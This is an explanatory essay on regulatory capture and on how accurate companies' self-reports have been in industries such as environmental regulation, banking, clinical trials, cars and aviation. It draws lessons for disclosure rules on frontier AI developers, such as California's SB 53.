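In 1892, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, because he expected the commission to help the railroads. He wrote that it satisfied the public demand for supervision, although its supervision was almost entirely nominal. In time, he predicted, it would become "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people" (quoted in Carpenter and Moss, *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, 2014). Carpenter and Moss caution that the letter shows only what one interested observer expected, not how the commission behaved.

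Carpenter and Moss call it *corrosive capture* when an industry makes regulation weaker than the law intended or the public interest requires. They judge in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that this is probably much more common today than attempts to expand regulation. A mild disclosure law would be an example if legislators had been ready to pass a stronger draft and replaced it under industry pressure. If nothing stronger ever had the votes, the mild law may be the best one available.

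Regulation can also help a company in court. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) describes how Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank in 1992 over credit card late fees. During the case, Citibank's main federal regulator proposed a rule that classified late fees as interest. Under federal law, this meant that only South Dakota, where Citibank had put its card business, could limit the bank's fees. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and Citibank won.

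An AI developer sued after an accident could point to its published framework and argue that it had done what the state asked. American courts usually treat compliance with a statute as evidence of reasonable care but not as a complete defence, so the framework would help the developer but not settle the case. It could also help the plaintiff if the developer had promised a safeguard and then dropped it.

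### Officials who depend on the firms

A regulator can also serve an industry because of what it knows or doesn't know. In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, Laffont and Tirole (1991) modelled a firm, its supervising agency, and a legislature that relies on the agency for information. If the agency learns something that would lead the legislature to treat the firm less generously, the firm has a reason to reward the agency for keeping quiet. The firm will offer at most what the secrecy is worth to it.

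The working paper *The politics of government decision-making* rejects the idea that regulation simply goes to the group willing to pay the most because, in its model, an interest group has more power when it benefits from the legislature's ignorance. One way to limit that power is to reduce what the group has at stake.

California's internal-use summaries fit this model fairly closely, since the act has no clause that lets the Office of Emergency Services pass them on to the Legislature. Suppose a summary contains a fact that would cost the developer $50 million if legislators knew it. The developer would be willing to pay up to $50 million for the office's silence, more plausibly through the prospect of a good job for an official than through a bribe. If the same fact went to several agencies or to the public, one office's silence would be worth much less. Disclosure can therefore weaken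 this kind of capture, but only if the information reaches people outside the agency that receives it.

Moss and Carpenter summarize work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty on complex industries, where regulators depend on specialized information that only companies have. Their decisions may then favor the industry even when officials are pursuing the public interest, but the result may still be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated.

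Officials can also have more information than they can use. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner 2010) uses *information capture* in this narrower sense. Federal agencies that write rules must consider every comment they receive, and nobody has to keep comments short or clear. Companies with money and technical staff can send letters, data, objections and petitions for as long as the process lasts. Public interest groups drop out because they lack the time and expertise to keep up, so the agency hears mostly from the companies. Wagner argues that this can happen even when officials are determined to resist pressure and no company is trying to manipulate them.

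If, hypothetically, eight developers each released four models a year with a 200-page report for each, officials would receive 6,400 pages. Someone who can study 30 pages a day would need about 213 working days to read them, not counting incident reports. New York's DIGIT office is the closest parallel to Wagner's argument because it can add reporting duties by rule and may receive a flood of comments when it tries. Among other reforms, Wagner proposes a filter that would make participants process their own information before they submit it. Illinois's machine-readable summaries could do some of that processing.

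Kwak describes a subtler influence, which he calls *cultural capture*. Regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, people with higher status, and people in their social circles. He draws on experiments in which players treated members of their own group better even when the researchers had formed the groups arbitrarily. In another, researchers labelled some players "stars" after a trivia quiz, and the stars received better offers when players divided money, even though the researchers had given out the labels more or less at random.

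These are games for small sums, and Kwak accepts that it is usually impossible to prove that cultural capture decided a policy. But he adds that status matters most where people have difficulty learning for themselves, and evaluating a frontier model is very difficult without a laboratory's help. An official who used to work with the developers' safety teams may understand their reports better than anyone else in the office, but may also accept their assumptions more readily than an outsider would. Under SB 53 the developers write their own standards, so an official could unconsciously adopt their idea of an acceptable risk.

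### What it takes to prove capture

Carpenter and Moss think people diagnose capture far too readily. Their three-part test requires anyone who alleges capture to set out a view of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, and then to show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. They must also show that the industry deliberately worked for this change, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

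Evidence of a motive or a benefit doesn't meet this standard of proof. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes to a federal cotton-dust rule once they had complied with it. He presumed that the rule now protected them from newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, broad public support or the difficulty of changing American law could also explain why the firms stopped. They also cite the economist Roger Noll, who warned that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some.

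Carpenter and Moss concede that the test for capture may miss real cases. It is especially likely to miss cultural capture, which leaves few traces. Failing to prove capture is therefore weak evidence that a regulator is independent.

People often infer that a rule must be bad because a large company supports it. Erick Erickson made this argument about Anthropic's support for outside audits in a September 2026 Townhall column, nearly all of which he disclosed was written by Anthropic's own model, Claude. He argued that audits are a fixed cost that a large company can absorb easily and a start-up cannot. That is a fair point about cost, but it establishes only a motive for Anthropic's support and a likely effect of the rule. The audits were still a proposal, so there was no policy change to trace yet.

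A large company's support for a rule is strong evidence that the rule is bad only if the company rarely supports good rules. Suppose half of all proposed rules are bad for the public, and the company supports 80 percent of the bad ones and 60 percent of the good ones. Learning that it supports a rule raises the chance that the rule is bad from 50 percent to only 57 percent. If it supported just 10 percent of good rules, the chance would rise to 89 percent.

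Even proof of capture wouldn't show that the public would be better off without the rule. Suppose a rule brings $100 million in benefits at a cost of $30 million, and industry pressure reduces its value by $40 million. The public still gains $30 million. Carpenter and Moss call this *weak capture*, and the sensible response is to repair the rule. In *strong capture*, the industry's influence does so much damage (more than $70 million in this example) that the public would be better off with no rule or a completely new one.

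A critic could repair the inference by comparing successive drafts of a law, finding a provision that got weaker, and using letters or lobbying records to show that legislators made the change because the company asked for it. Requests that legislators refused also matter because they show the limits of the company's influence. The company's positions on other provisions can help distinguish between its possible motives.

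| Why the company supports disclosure | Exemption for small developers | Outside audits | Approval before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| To raise rivals' costs | Opposes it | Supports them if the cost is mostly fixed | May support it if rivals would struggle to get approval |
| To keep stricter rules away | Has little reason to object | Opposes them if they would expose much | Opposes it |
| Because it thinks the rule is right | Supports it where small developers pose little risk | Supports them even at its own expense | Depends on how large it thinks the risk is |

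A company's public statements are weak evidence on any of these points, because it can endorse a strict proposal that it expects to fail. Its lobbyists' private requests are more reliable evidence when the proposal has a real chance of passing.

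## How accurate are company reports in other regulated industries?

Companies in other industries have reported on themselves for decades. In a few cases, researchers have checked these reports against a second source, such as an inspector's findings, air monitor readings or another bank's estimate. Most of these comparisons suggest that companies underreport bad news. The gap ranges from modest to enormous, and researchers often cannot tell whether it is deliberate or a mistake.

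### Self-audits and inspections in Norway

Norway's environmental agency produced unusually clean evidence by choosing at random how it checked each company. In 2007 it began enforcing rules on hazardous substances in goods imported from Asia, such as toys, electronics and construction products. It got a list of about 2,000 importers from customs records. Officials visited some randomly chosen firms and filled in a form on the spot, while others, also chosen at random, filled in the same form themselves and mailed it back. Agency staff then judged from each form whether the firm was breaking the rules.

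Telle (2012), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, analysed all 534 audits from 2008 to 2010, which comprised 114 visits and 420 self-audits. The visits turned up at least one violation at 54 percent of firms, and the self-audits at 30 percent. Since chance decided which firms got a visit, the true rate should have been about the same in both groups. The self-audits therefore missed about 44 percent of the firms that a visit would have caught. (The paper says 80 percent, which is the same gap measured from the lower figure.)

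A clean self-audit gave the agency only limited evidence that a firm was following the rules. Out of 100 firms, 54 would have a violation that an agency visit could find, but only 30 would admit to one. If all 30 admissions are genuine, 24 of the 70 firms that submit clean audits are breaking the rules. A clean audit therefore lowers the chance of a violation from 54 percent to about 34 percent.

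The experiment can't show why firms failed to report so many violations. Some may have hidden them, and others may not have known the rules well enough to notice them. The agency didn't record how serious each violation was, so the unreported ones could have been minor. The sample was small, and it covered importers that the agency had hardly checked before 2007. Companies with more experience of inspections might report more fully, or they might be better at hiding violations.

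Self-audits did seem to reduce violations. Of the firms the agency had audited the year before, 26 percent had a violation, compared with 41 percent of the others. A visit lowered the following year's violation rate by 28 percentage points, and a self-audit by 12. Some firms may only have learned which answers lead to trouble, although Telle found nearly the same overall effect after accounting for whether the second audit was a visit or a self-audit.

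The agency also sent some firms a letter warning that it would audit more often, but the letter had no detectable effect. Telle suspects that this was because the agency normally warns violators before penalising them, so a firm could wait until it was caught and then comply. In the earlier inequality, a higher chance of discovery (*p*) does little if the penalty for a first discovery (*F*) is close to zero.

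### Toxic releases and air monitors

American factories above a certain size must report how much of each listed chemical they release every year, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures in its Toxics Release Inventory. Reported emissions fell by 48 percent during the 1990s. Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, checked whether the EPA's air monitors showed a similar fall. According to Long, Stretesky and colleagues (2023), in *Validity and Self-Reported Data*, Marchi and Hamilton compared readings for 12 pollutants from more than 5,000 monitoring stations with reports from factories within 50 kilometres. Large drops in reported emissions did not always coincide with similar drops in the monitor readings.

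That mismatch doesn't prove that any particular factory misreported, because a monitor can also pick up pollution from traffic, from small firms that don't have to report, and from more distant sources. Marchi and Hamilton therefore added a second test, based on the first digits of the reported numbers.

In many large sets of numbers that span several orders of magnitude, low first digits are more common than high ones. According to Benford's law, the share of numbers that begin with the digit *d* is

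log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*).

About 30 percent of the numbers should begin with 1 and fewer than 5 percent with 9. Made-up numbers tend not to follow this pattern. When monitor readings for a chemical mostly began with low digits, Marchi and Hamilton expected the factories' reports to do the same. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not fit the pattern. Long and colleagues describe these as the two chemicals on the list that people considered most dangerous. Factories may therefore have been least accurate where an honest figure would have caused them the most trouble.

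*Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law* (2024), a later study, was more reassuring. It examined total releases from 7,684 sites and found that the digits fitted the law closely, which it took as a sign that errors and manipulation were not widespread. But the totals combine all chemicals, so bad figures for lead could easily go unnoticed. The test can catch invented numbers, but it would also miss consistent understatement. If every factory reported exactly half of its true emissions, the digits would still follow Benford's law.

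Accuracy can also change over time. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahren, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) used digit tests to compare lead reports from before and after a major change in EPA rules in 2001, and found an improvement. Some errors make a company look worse than it is. ProPublica found reported emissions that seemed to show flagrant misconduct and a serious threat to health, then discovered that the figures were wrong.

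The largest gap comes from Canada's oil sands. In 2018, He, Ditto and colleagues flew an aircraft around and downwind of 12 facilities in Alberta, measuring all the carbon in organic gases except methane (*Total organic carbon measurements reveal major gaps in petrochemical emissions reporting*, 2024). At the three facilities with the highest emissions, estimated annual emissions were 20 to 64 times what the companies had reported. Together, the surveyed facilities emitted about 1.6 million tonnes of carbon a year, slightly more than the official inventory gave for all human sources in Canada combined.

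He and colleagues had to estimate a full year's emissions from flights between April and July, but both of their methods gave totals far above those reported. Most of the missing carbon was in heavier compounds that companies don't routinely measure, although one of the two government inventories, national and provincial, requires oil sands operators to include them. So a company could have measured the usual compounds correctly and still missed most of its emissions.

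Official methods can produce the same kind of error. Many American plants estimate their emissions with standard multipliers from the EPA instead of measuring them, and Scientific American's *Bad Science Underlies EPA's Air Pollution Program* reports that these multipliers often underestimate emissions. A plant can therefore file an inaccurate report without breaking the law, and checking its arithmetic wouldn't reveal the error.

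### Banks that estimate their own risk

A bank has to fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, so that it can absorb losses. Under the Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, a bank could use its own models to calculate how much capital it needed. The most important input is the probability that a borrower will default within a year. A lower estimate lets the bank hold less capital, so the bank has a reason to be optimistic. Supervisors had to approve each model before a bank could use it for this purpose, which is far more scrutiny than the Norwegian importers got.

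Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, studied loans of at least €1.5 million in the German central bank's credit register from 2008 to 2012. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in their sample adopted the model-based approach, but these were the largest and made about half of the loans. Because supervisors approved the models in stages, two banks lending to the same company could both estimate its chance of default, while only one bank's estimate affected that bank's own capital requirement. The two estimates should have been similar because they measured the same risk.

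When the estimate affected the capital requirement, it was 22 to 29 percent lower. For a typical borrower, that reduced the required capital by roughly 12 to 17 percent.

The table compares all the loans that these 45 banks made under each approach.

| | Estimate affects required capital | Estimate does not affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, range over the five years | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
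| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The loans with lower reported risk defaulted more often. The banks also charged more interest on them, which suggests they knew the loans were risky. Behn and colleagues calculate that if the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion in capital, or 76 percent more.

The same banks did not underestimate defaults on their other loans, so the recession of 2008 and 2009 doesn't explain the underestimates. The approved models were also better at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who wouldn't, so the errors weren't simply the result of worse models. The underestimates were larger at banks that were short of capital and had more to gain from low estimates.

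Behn and colleagues found no sign that banks cut their estimate for an existing borrower when that estimate began to affect capital. The bias was stronger in loans that banks made after the reform. The researchers say their paper is not about outright fraud. Many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, so a bank could make a long series of defensible choices that all happened to lower the result. The gap was wider under the version of the rules that let banks set more of the inputs.

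The reform also helped the large banks commercially. Those that adopted the models increased their lending by about 9 percent relative to banks that kept the standard approach. A self-reporting rule can therefore weaken oversight and favour big firms at the same time. The study did not weigh these drawbacks against the reform's possible benefits, such as more lending.

American evidence points in a similar direction but is less uniform. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, looked at syndicated loans, in which several banks lend to the same borrower. Banks' estimates of default probability could differ by as much as one percentage point across a whole portfolio. The published version, *Banks' incentives and inconsistent risk models*, finds that banks with less capital reported lower risk, especially on large, risky and opaque loans. But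 Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, compared nine large American banks and found that their estimates differed a lot but only a few banks were systematically high or low, so some of the disagreement is probably honest uncertainty.

### Clinical trials with missing results

Missing reports are easier to count than inaccurate ones. A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of completing the trial. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) used the site's records to identify 4,209 trials with results due. Sponsors had submitted results on time for 41 percent of these trials and late for another 23 percent, leaving 36 percent with no results submitted.

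Companies complied more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, and sponsors with many trials complied more often than those with few. A lack of staff or attention may explain much of the lateness, since companies with a drug to sell might be expected to do worst if the main cause were hiding bad results. A large organisation can more easily afford someone whose job is to file on time.

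The study measured only whether sponsors had posted results, so a sponsor that posted incomplete or misleading results on time would have counted as compliant. The researchers also had to rely on sponsors' own register entries to work out which trials the law covered.

Officials could see this failure without an inspection. The law allows the Food and Drug Administration to fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day, but the agency had fined nobody by the time of the study. It sent its first formal notice of non-compliance in April 2021, more than three years after the first results covered by the study were due.

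### Vehicle defects and a robotaxi crash

Carmakers in the United States must notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days of determining that a vehicle has a safety defect. The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small General Motors cars could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. In a 2015 agreement with federal prosecutors, General Motors admitted that some staff knew by the spring of 2012 that the switch could stop airbags from working. The company did not begin the recall until February 2014. A compensation fund later linked the defect to 124 deaths.

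Anton Valukas, a former prosecutor GM hired to investigate, reported in 2014 that engineers had for years treated the stalling as a customer convenience issue rather than a safety issue. The duty to report safety defects does not cover inconveniences, so this early classification helped keep the problem out of the reporting system. GM paid NHTSA a civil penalty of $35 million, then the legal maximum, and later forfeited $900 million under the agreement with prosecutors.

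A law passed in 2000 requires carmakers to tell NHTSA regularly about claims that their vehicles have killed or injured someone. Honda disclosed in 2014 that it had left out 1,729 such claims over 11 years, more than the 1,144 it had reported. It blamed data-entry and programming errors and an overly narrow interpretation of what counted as a written claim. In January 2015 it agreed to pay $70 million, half of it for the missing death and injury claims and half for failing to report warranty claims and similar information.

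NHTSA could have caught this earlier. Injured people and their lawyers had copies of many of the claims, and a carmaker that reports unusually few claims for the number of cars it sells should attract attention. But the Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2015 that the agency had no effective process for checking that manufacturers' reports were complete and accurate.

Cruise, GM's robotaxi subsidiary, came closer to deliberate deception. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's written report to NHTSA the next day described the collision but left out the dragging, although many Cruise employees already knew about it. Another report later that month also left it out.

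Cruise's staff also showed officials a video of the crash. According to a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, the staff meant the video to show what had happened, but a poor internet connection interfered with it in some meetings and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not conclude that staff had set out to mislead. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to prosecutors that it had filed a false written report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. It had already agreed to a civil penalty of $1.5 million.

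Those sums were small compared with the commercial damage. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Officials were also very likely to find out, because the full video existed and they could ask for it. By the earlier calculation, honesty would have cost Cruise less. Its conduct is a reason to doubt that the threat of a large enough loss will always make a company report truthfully, since people under pressure may not do the calculation.

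### Which failures a regulator can detect

Intent is often unclear, so it is more useful to sort reporting failures by what an official would need in order to notice them. A single report can belong in more than one row. For example, Cruise's report left out information, and the omission was serious enough that the company admitted the report was false.

| Failure | Example | What could reveal it | Main difficulty |
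|---|---|---|---|
| Outright falsehood | Invented emission figures, if that is why the digits for lead and nitric acid look wrong | Raw records, independent measurements, employees who speak up | A plausible false number looks like a true one |
| Lateness | Missing clinical-trial results | A public register with due dates | Some deadlines start only when the company discovers a problem |
| Omission | The dragging in Cruise's report | Full video or logs, witnesses, police and court records | An official must suspect that something is missing |
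| Favourable modelling | German banks' default estimates | Other companies' estimates of the same risk, later outcomes | All companies may be optimistic in the same way |
| Narrow reading of a definition | Honda's idea of a written claim | The company's internal rules for what it counts, comparison with rivals | The company may sincerely believe that it complied |

When a reporting deadline runs from an event that outsiders can see, lateness is the easiest failure to detect. Anyone can use a clinical trial's registered completion date to work out when its results are due. GM's deadline started when the company concluded that the switch was a safety defect, so nobody outside the company could tell when the report was due.

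Officials can also check a good deal without visiting a factory. According to EPA's *TRI Data Quality*, the agency looks for large changes from one year to the next, identical figures in successive years, and reports that conflict with what a factory told another EPA programme. These checks should catch careless companies, but a company that understates its emissions by a steady amount and tells every programme the same thing would probably pass.

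Favourable modelling is harder to detect, because each choice may look reasonable in isolation. Behn and colleagues could detect it because many borrowers had loans from several banks and enough of them defaulted to allow a reliable comparison. A supervisor looking at one bank's model would have had neither advantage. *Model-Based Capital Regulation* (2025), a review by the same three economists, reports that banks had less room for discretion when their supervisors were more distant from them, so who the supervisor is may also matter.

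To find omissions and narrow definitions, officials need access to material that the company did not choose to send. They could ask which events a company considered and decided not to report, and why. That would have been a direct way to find Honda's missing claims, though it would not reveal events the company never logged.

A regulator that can't afford to inspect every company can still inspect a few at random. In Norway, 114 visits were enough to show that hundreds of self-audits had missed a large share of violations. The self-audits put the violation rate at 30 percent, and without the visits the agency would have had no way of knowing that this was too low.

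## When has reported information helped regulators act?

Three months before California enacted SB 53, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argued that a system for reporting harm from AI would let officials monitor models after release, and that existing agencies could deal with some of the problems it uncovered. Other industries have had similar systems for decades. Some led to repairs or cleaner factories, while others produced paperwork and changed little. An accurate report helps only if someone who understands it can act on it.

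### Pilots who report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its way into Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. After one of its crews had a similar incident that October, United Airlines had shared the warning only within the company. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting programme the next year, but pilots had reason not to use it because the FAA could fine them or suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead, and the FAA still pays for the system.

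NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), through which pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report anything that seemed unsafe. People who inadvertently broke a rule avoid a fine or suspension if they report within 10 days and have had a clean record for the previous five years, although the FAA may still record the violation. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or incompetence. According to NASA (2016), a federal regulation also stops the FAA from using the reports in enforcement, except in cases involving accidents or crimes.

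Two analysts read each report within five working days. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, and can telephone the sender if something is unclear. NASA then removes the names, destroys the original, and alerts whoever can fix the hazard. In 2023, for example, the FAA arranged to correct two charts after an alert that they showed different directions for aircraft to circle while waiting near a radio beacon. After another alert, Los Angeles airport decided to repaint and enlarge a marking that pilots could misread in bad weather.

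By the end of 2023, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, about one for every 278 reports. NASA can't order anyone to act on an alert. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) cites a 2004 finding by government auditors that the FAA and NASA had no formal national evaluation of the system's effectiveness. The number of reports doesn't measure safety, and SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* advises caution about statistics based on ASRS reports. Reports fell by 39 percent in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, but that doesn't mean each flight became safer.

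The evidence for the Aviation Safety Reporting System is a long list of specific repairs, not a measured fall in accidents. It is still good evidence that officials can learn things from reports that they would otherwise have missed. But the reports come from individuals, many of whom describe someone else's mistake, such as an error in a chart. A pilot gains legal protection by reporting and loses very little, while a company that reports a fault in its own product could lose customers even if it were immune from fines.

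### Water customers and factory neighbours

Before 1999, American water suppliers had to tell state officials when they broke drinking-water standards. Since then, they have also had to give their customers an annual report on contaminants and violations. The reports are a useful test of the effect of publicity because regulators were already supposed to have the information.

In *The impacts of the "right to know"* (2008), Bennear and Olmstead studied 517 Massachusetts water systems from 1990 to 2003. Systems serving at least 10,000 people had to mail customers a report on their water quality, while smaller ones only had to make it available. The larger systems had been breaking a standard about once every two years. Mailing the reports reduced their total violations by 30 to 44 percent and their more serious health violations by 40 to 57 percent.

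*Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2023) repeated the test on 46,900 water systems across the country. It matched systems above each size threshold with similar ones below it, then compared how their health violations changed after 1998, the first year the reports covered.

| People served | Minimum duty | Effect on health violations |
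|---|---|---|
| Up to 500 | Provide the report on request | Comparison group |
| 501 to 9,999 | Publish it locally, such as in a newspaper | About 33% fewer, averaged over all systems serving more than 500 |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | Mail it to customers | No clear extra effect in the main comparison |
| 100,000 or more | Mail it and post it online | Extra reduction in the main comparison, but not when all the duties were in one model |

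The 33 percent reduction is about 0.04 fewer violations per system per year, from an average of 0.12. It lasted until at least 2001, when the data end. But when Baker and colleagues left out systems serving more than 10,000 people and used their fuller adjustment for size, they no longer found an effect, so larger systems may account for much of the improvement.

It isn't clear why the reports worked. Lost sales are an unlikely explanation, because customers can rarely switch suppliers and drink only a tiny share of the water they buy. Bennear and Olmstead first suspected political pressure, since the suppliers already knew about their violations. But in the national study, the effect didn't vary consistently with customers' income, education or politics. Baker and colleagues now think it more likely that preparing the reports led operators to improve their procedures.

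Some of the improvement could also be only in the reported numbers. *Sampling out* (Bennear, Jessoe and Olmstead, 2009) found that Massachusetts water systems took extra samples to avoid violating a rule on bacteria. The rule allowed no more than 5 percent of a large system's monthly samples to test positive. If 3 of 40 samples tested positive, the share would be 7.5 percent. Taking another 20 samples, all clean, would lower it to 5 percent and avoid the violation without making the water any cleaner.

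Contaminant readings are harder to misinterpret than counts of violations. In *Water Works*, Keiser, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) collected 266 million readings from 48 states. The share above current health limits fell by half between 2003 and 2019. An earlier study found that reported violations had doubled between 1982 and 2015, which could mean dirtier water, stricter standards or better reporting. Keiser and colleagues did not test the customer reports, but they found that federal loans for water systems reduced the share of readings above the limits by nearly 10 percent. Suppliers that can't afford better equipment may need loans more than publicity.

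The Toxics Release Inventory, the public register of factories' chemical releases, also put pressure on companies. The economist James Hamilton found that publicly traded companies in the register lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out in 1989. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen later found that the companies whose share prices fell most went on to cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries.

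The register helped officials as well. The EPA used it to choose 17 chemicals for a programme that asked companies to make voluntary cuts. Congress also had the first national totals while it was debating the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, which led to rules that made many chemical plants control pollution as well as the best plants of their kind. This is a clear case of disclosure informing stricter regulation. However, the register's own effect is harder to isolate because the new rules must account for some of the fall in reported emissions during the 1990s, and no comparable figures exist from before the register.

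Some of the fall came from changes in reporting. A factory generally has to report a chemical only if it makes or processes at least 25,000 pounds of it in a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. If it cuts its use from 10,100 to 9,900 pounds, its reported emissions can drop to zero even though its real emissions have hardly changed. Bennear estimated in 2008 that this could account for up to 40 percent of the reported decline in Massachusetts. Reported emissions can also fall when a factory changes its estimation method. The register probably reduced pollution, given how companies responded to the bad publicity, but nobody can say with confidence by how much.

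### Chemical companies and nuclear plants

The register also let researchers check chemical companies' claims about themselves. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The industry's main US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join.

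*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes a programme with more than 100 recommended practices but no set targets for pollution. Its code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could meet by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the results, signed by the chief executive, to the association. Nobody outside the company had to check them. When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

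King and Lenox compared members of Responsible Care with other chemical companies, using register data on 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. To make the comparison fair, they weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit. Members were dirtier than similar companies when the programme began, and they then improved more slowly. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox looked at how the same companies changed over time. That test was weak, however, because few companies had joined or left. The study is therefore better evidence that Responsible Care did not help than that it did harm.

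Pollution at the companies that chose to join might also have followed a different trend even if they hadn't joined. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed this by using the circumstances of a company's other plants to predict whether it would join. In a draft of the study, they found no reduction in pollution at members' plants. In several versions of the analysis, toxicity-weighted air pollution relative to plant size was 7 to 9 percent higher at members' plants, and their published estimates of the increase were larger.

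The programme's record is better on accidents than on routine pollution, possibly because an accident can wreck a company's own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69 percent reduction. Using a different method, they estimated a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic found that the programme's later requirement for outside certification had no statistically significant effect on accidents.

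Responsible Care may have improved the chemical industry's reputation more than it reduced emissions. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that after the programme began, an accident at one company did less harm to the others. A company could get that benefit without cutting its pollution.

The nuclear industry created a much tougher body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. About every two years, INPO sends inspection teams that include staff from rival companies to its members' plants. It grades each plant and shows the grades privately to the industry's chief executives. The industry's insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. The public doesn't see INPO's reports.

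The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also has its own full-time inspectors at each plant. A company that ignores INPO therefore has to worry about a regulator that can close the plant. According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice chosen to share its assessment with the NRC, and the NRC once ordered a shutdown in response. They suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from outsiders who know enough to judge a company's performance.

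Unplanned automatic reactor shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from several a year per reactor around 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO probably contributed to the decline, but the NRC was also getting stricter, and companies had a financial interest in keeping their reactors running. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries, almost every company tends to join a programme like INPO's at once, which leaves no non-members for comparison.

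Having two sets of inspectors didn't always work. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel on top of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. NRC inspectors at the plant had known of some warning signs but not how serious they were. The agency had considered ordering an early shutdown, then let the reactor run for several more weeks after the company gave it assurances. The company later paid $28 million and admitted that employees had made false statements to the NRC.

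### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has far too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so the law lets it delegate much of the work to the manufacturer's employees. At Boeing, a few dozen FAA officials oversaw roughly 1,500 employees in this role. These employees were supposed to represent the FAA's interests, but Boeing paid them. In a 2016 company survey that congressional investigators later obtained, 39 percent of respondents said they had felt potential undue pressure.

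The 737 MAX had a new flight-control system called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. Boeing first designed it to make small adjustments at high speed. In 2016 the company extended it to low speeds and made it about four times as powerful. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, so one faulty reading could trigger it repeatedly.

The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents explaining a change to MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight-control software. FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training requirements said they did not. The training officials agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those officials about the system, although a jury later acquitted the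 only one prosecutors charged.

In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia after a faulty sensor set off MCAS, killing 189 people. An FAA analysis that December estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157.

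At first the FAA lacked the information it needed, but by December 2018 it had an alarming estimate. It could have grounded the 737 MAX then but did not do so until after the second crash. After the first crash, several American pilots had also reported concerns about the plane to NASA, which could pass such warnings on but had to leave any grounding to the FAA. One pilot complained that the manual didn't adequately explain the plane's systems.

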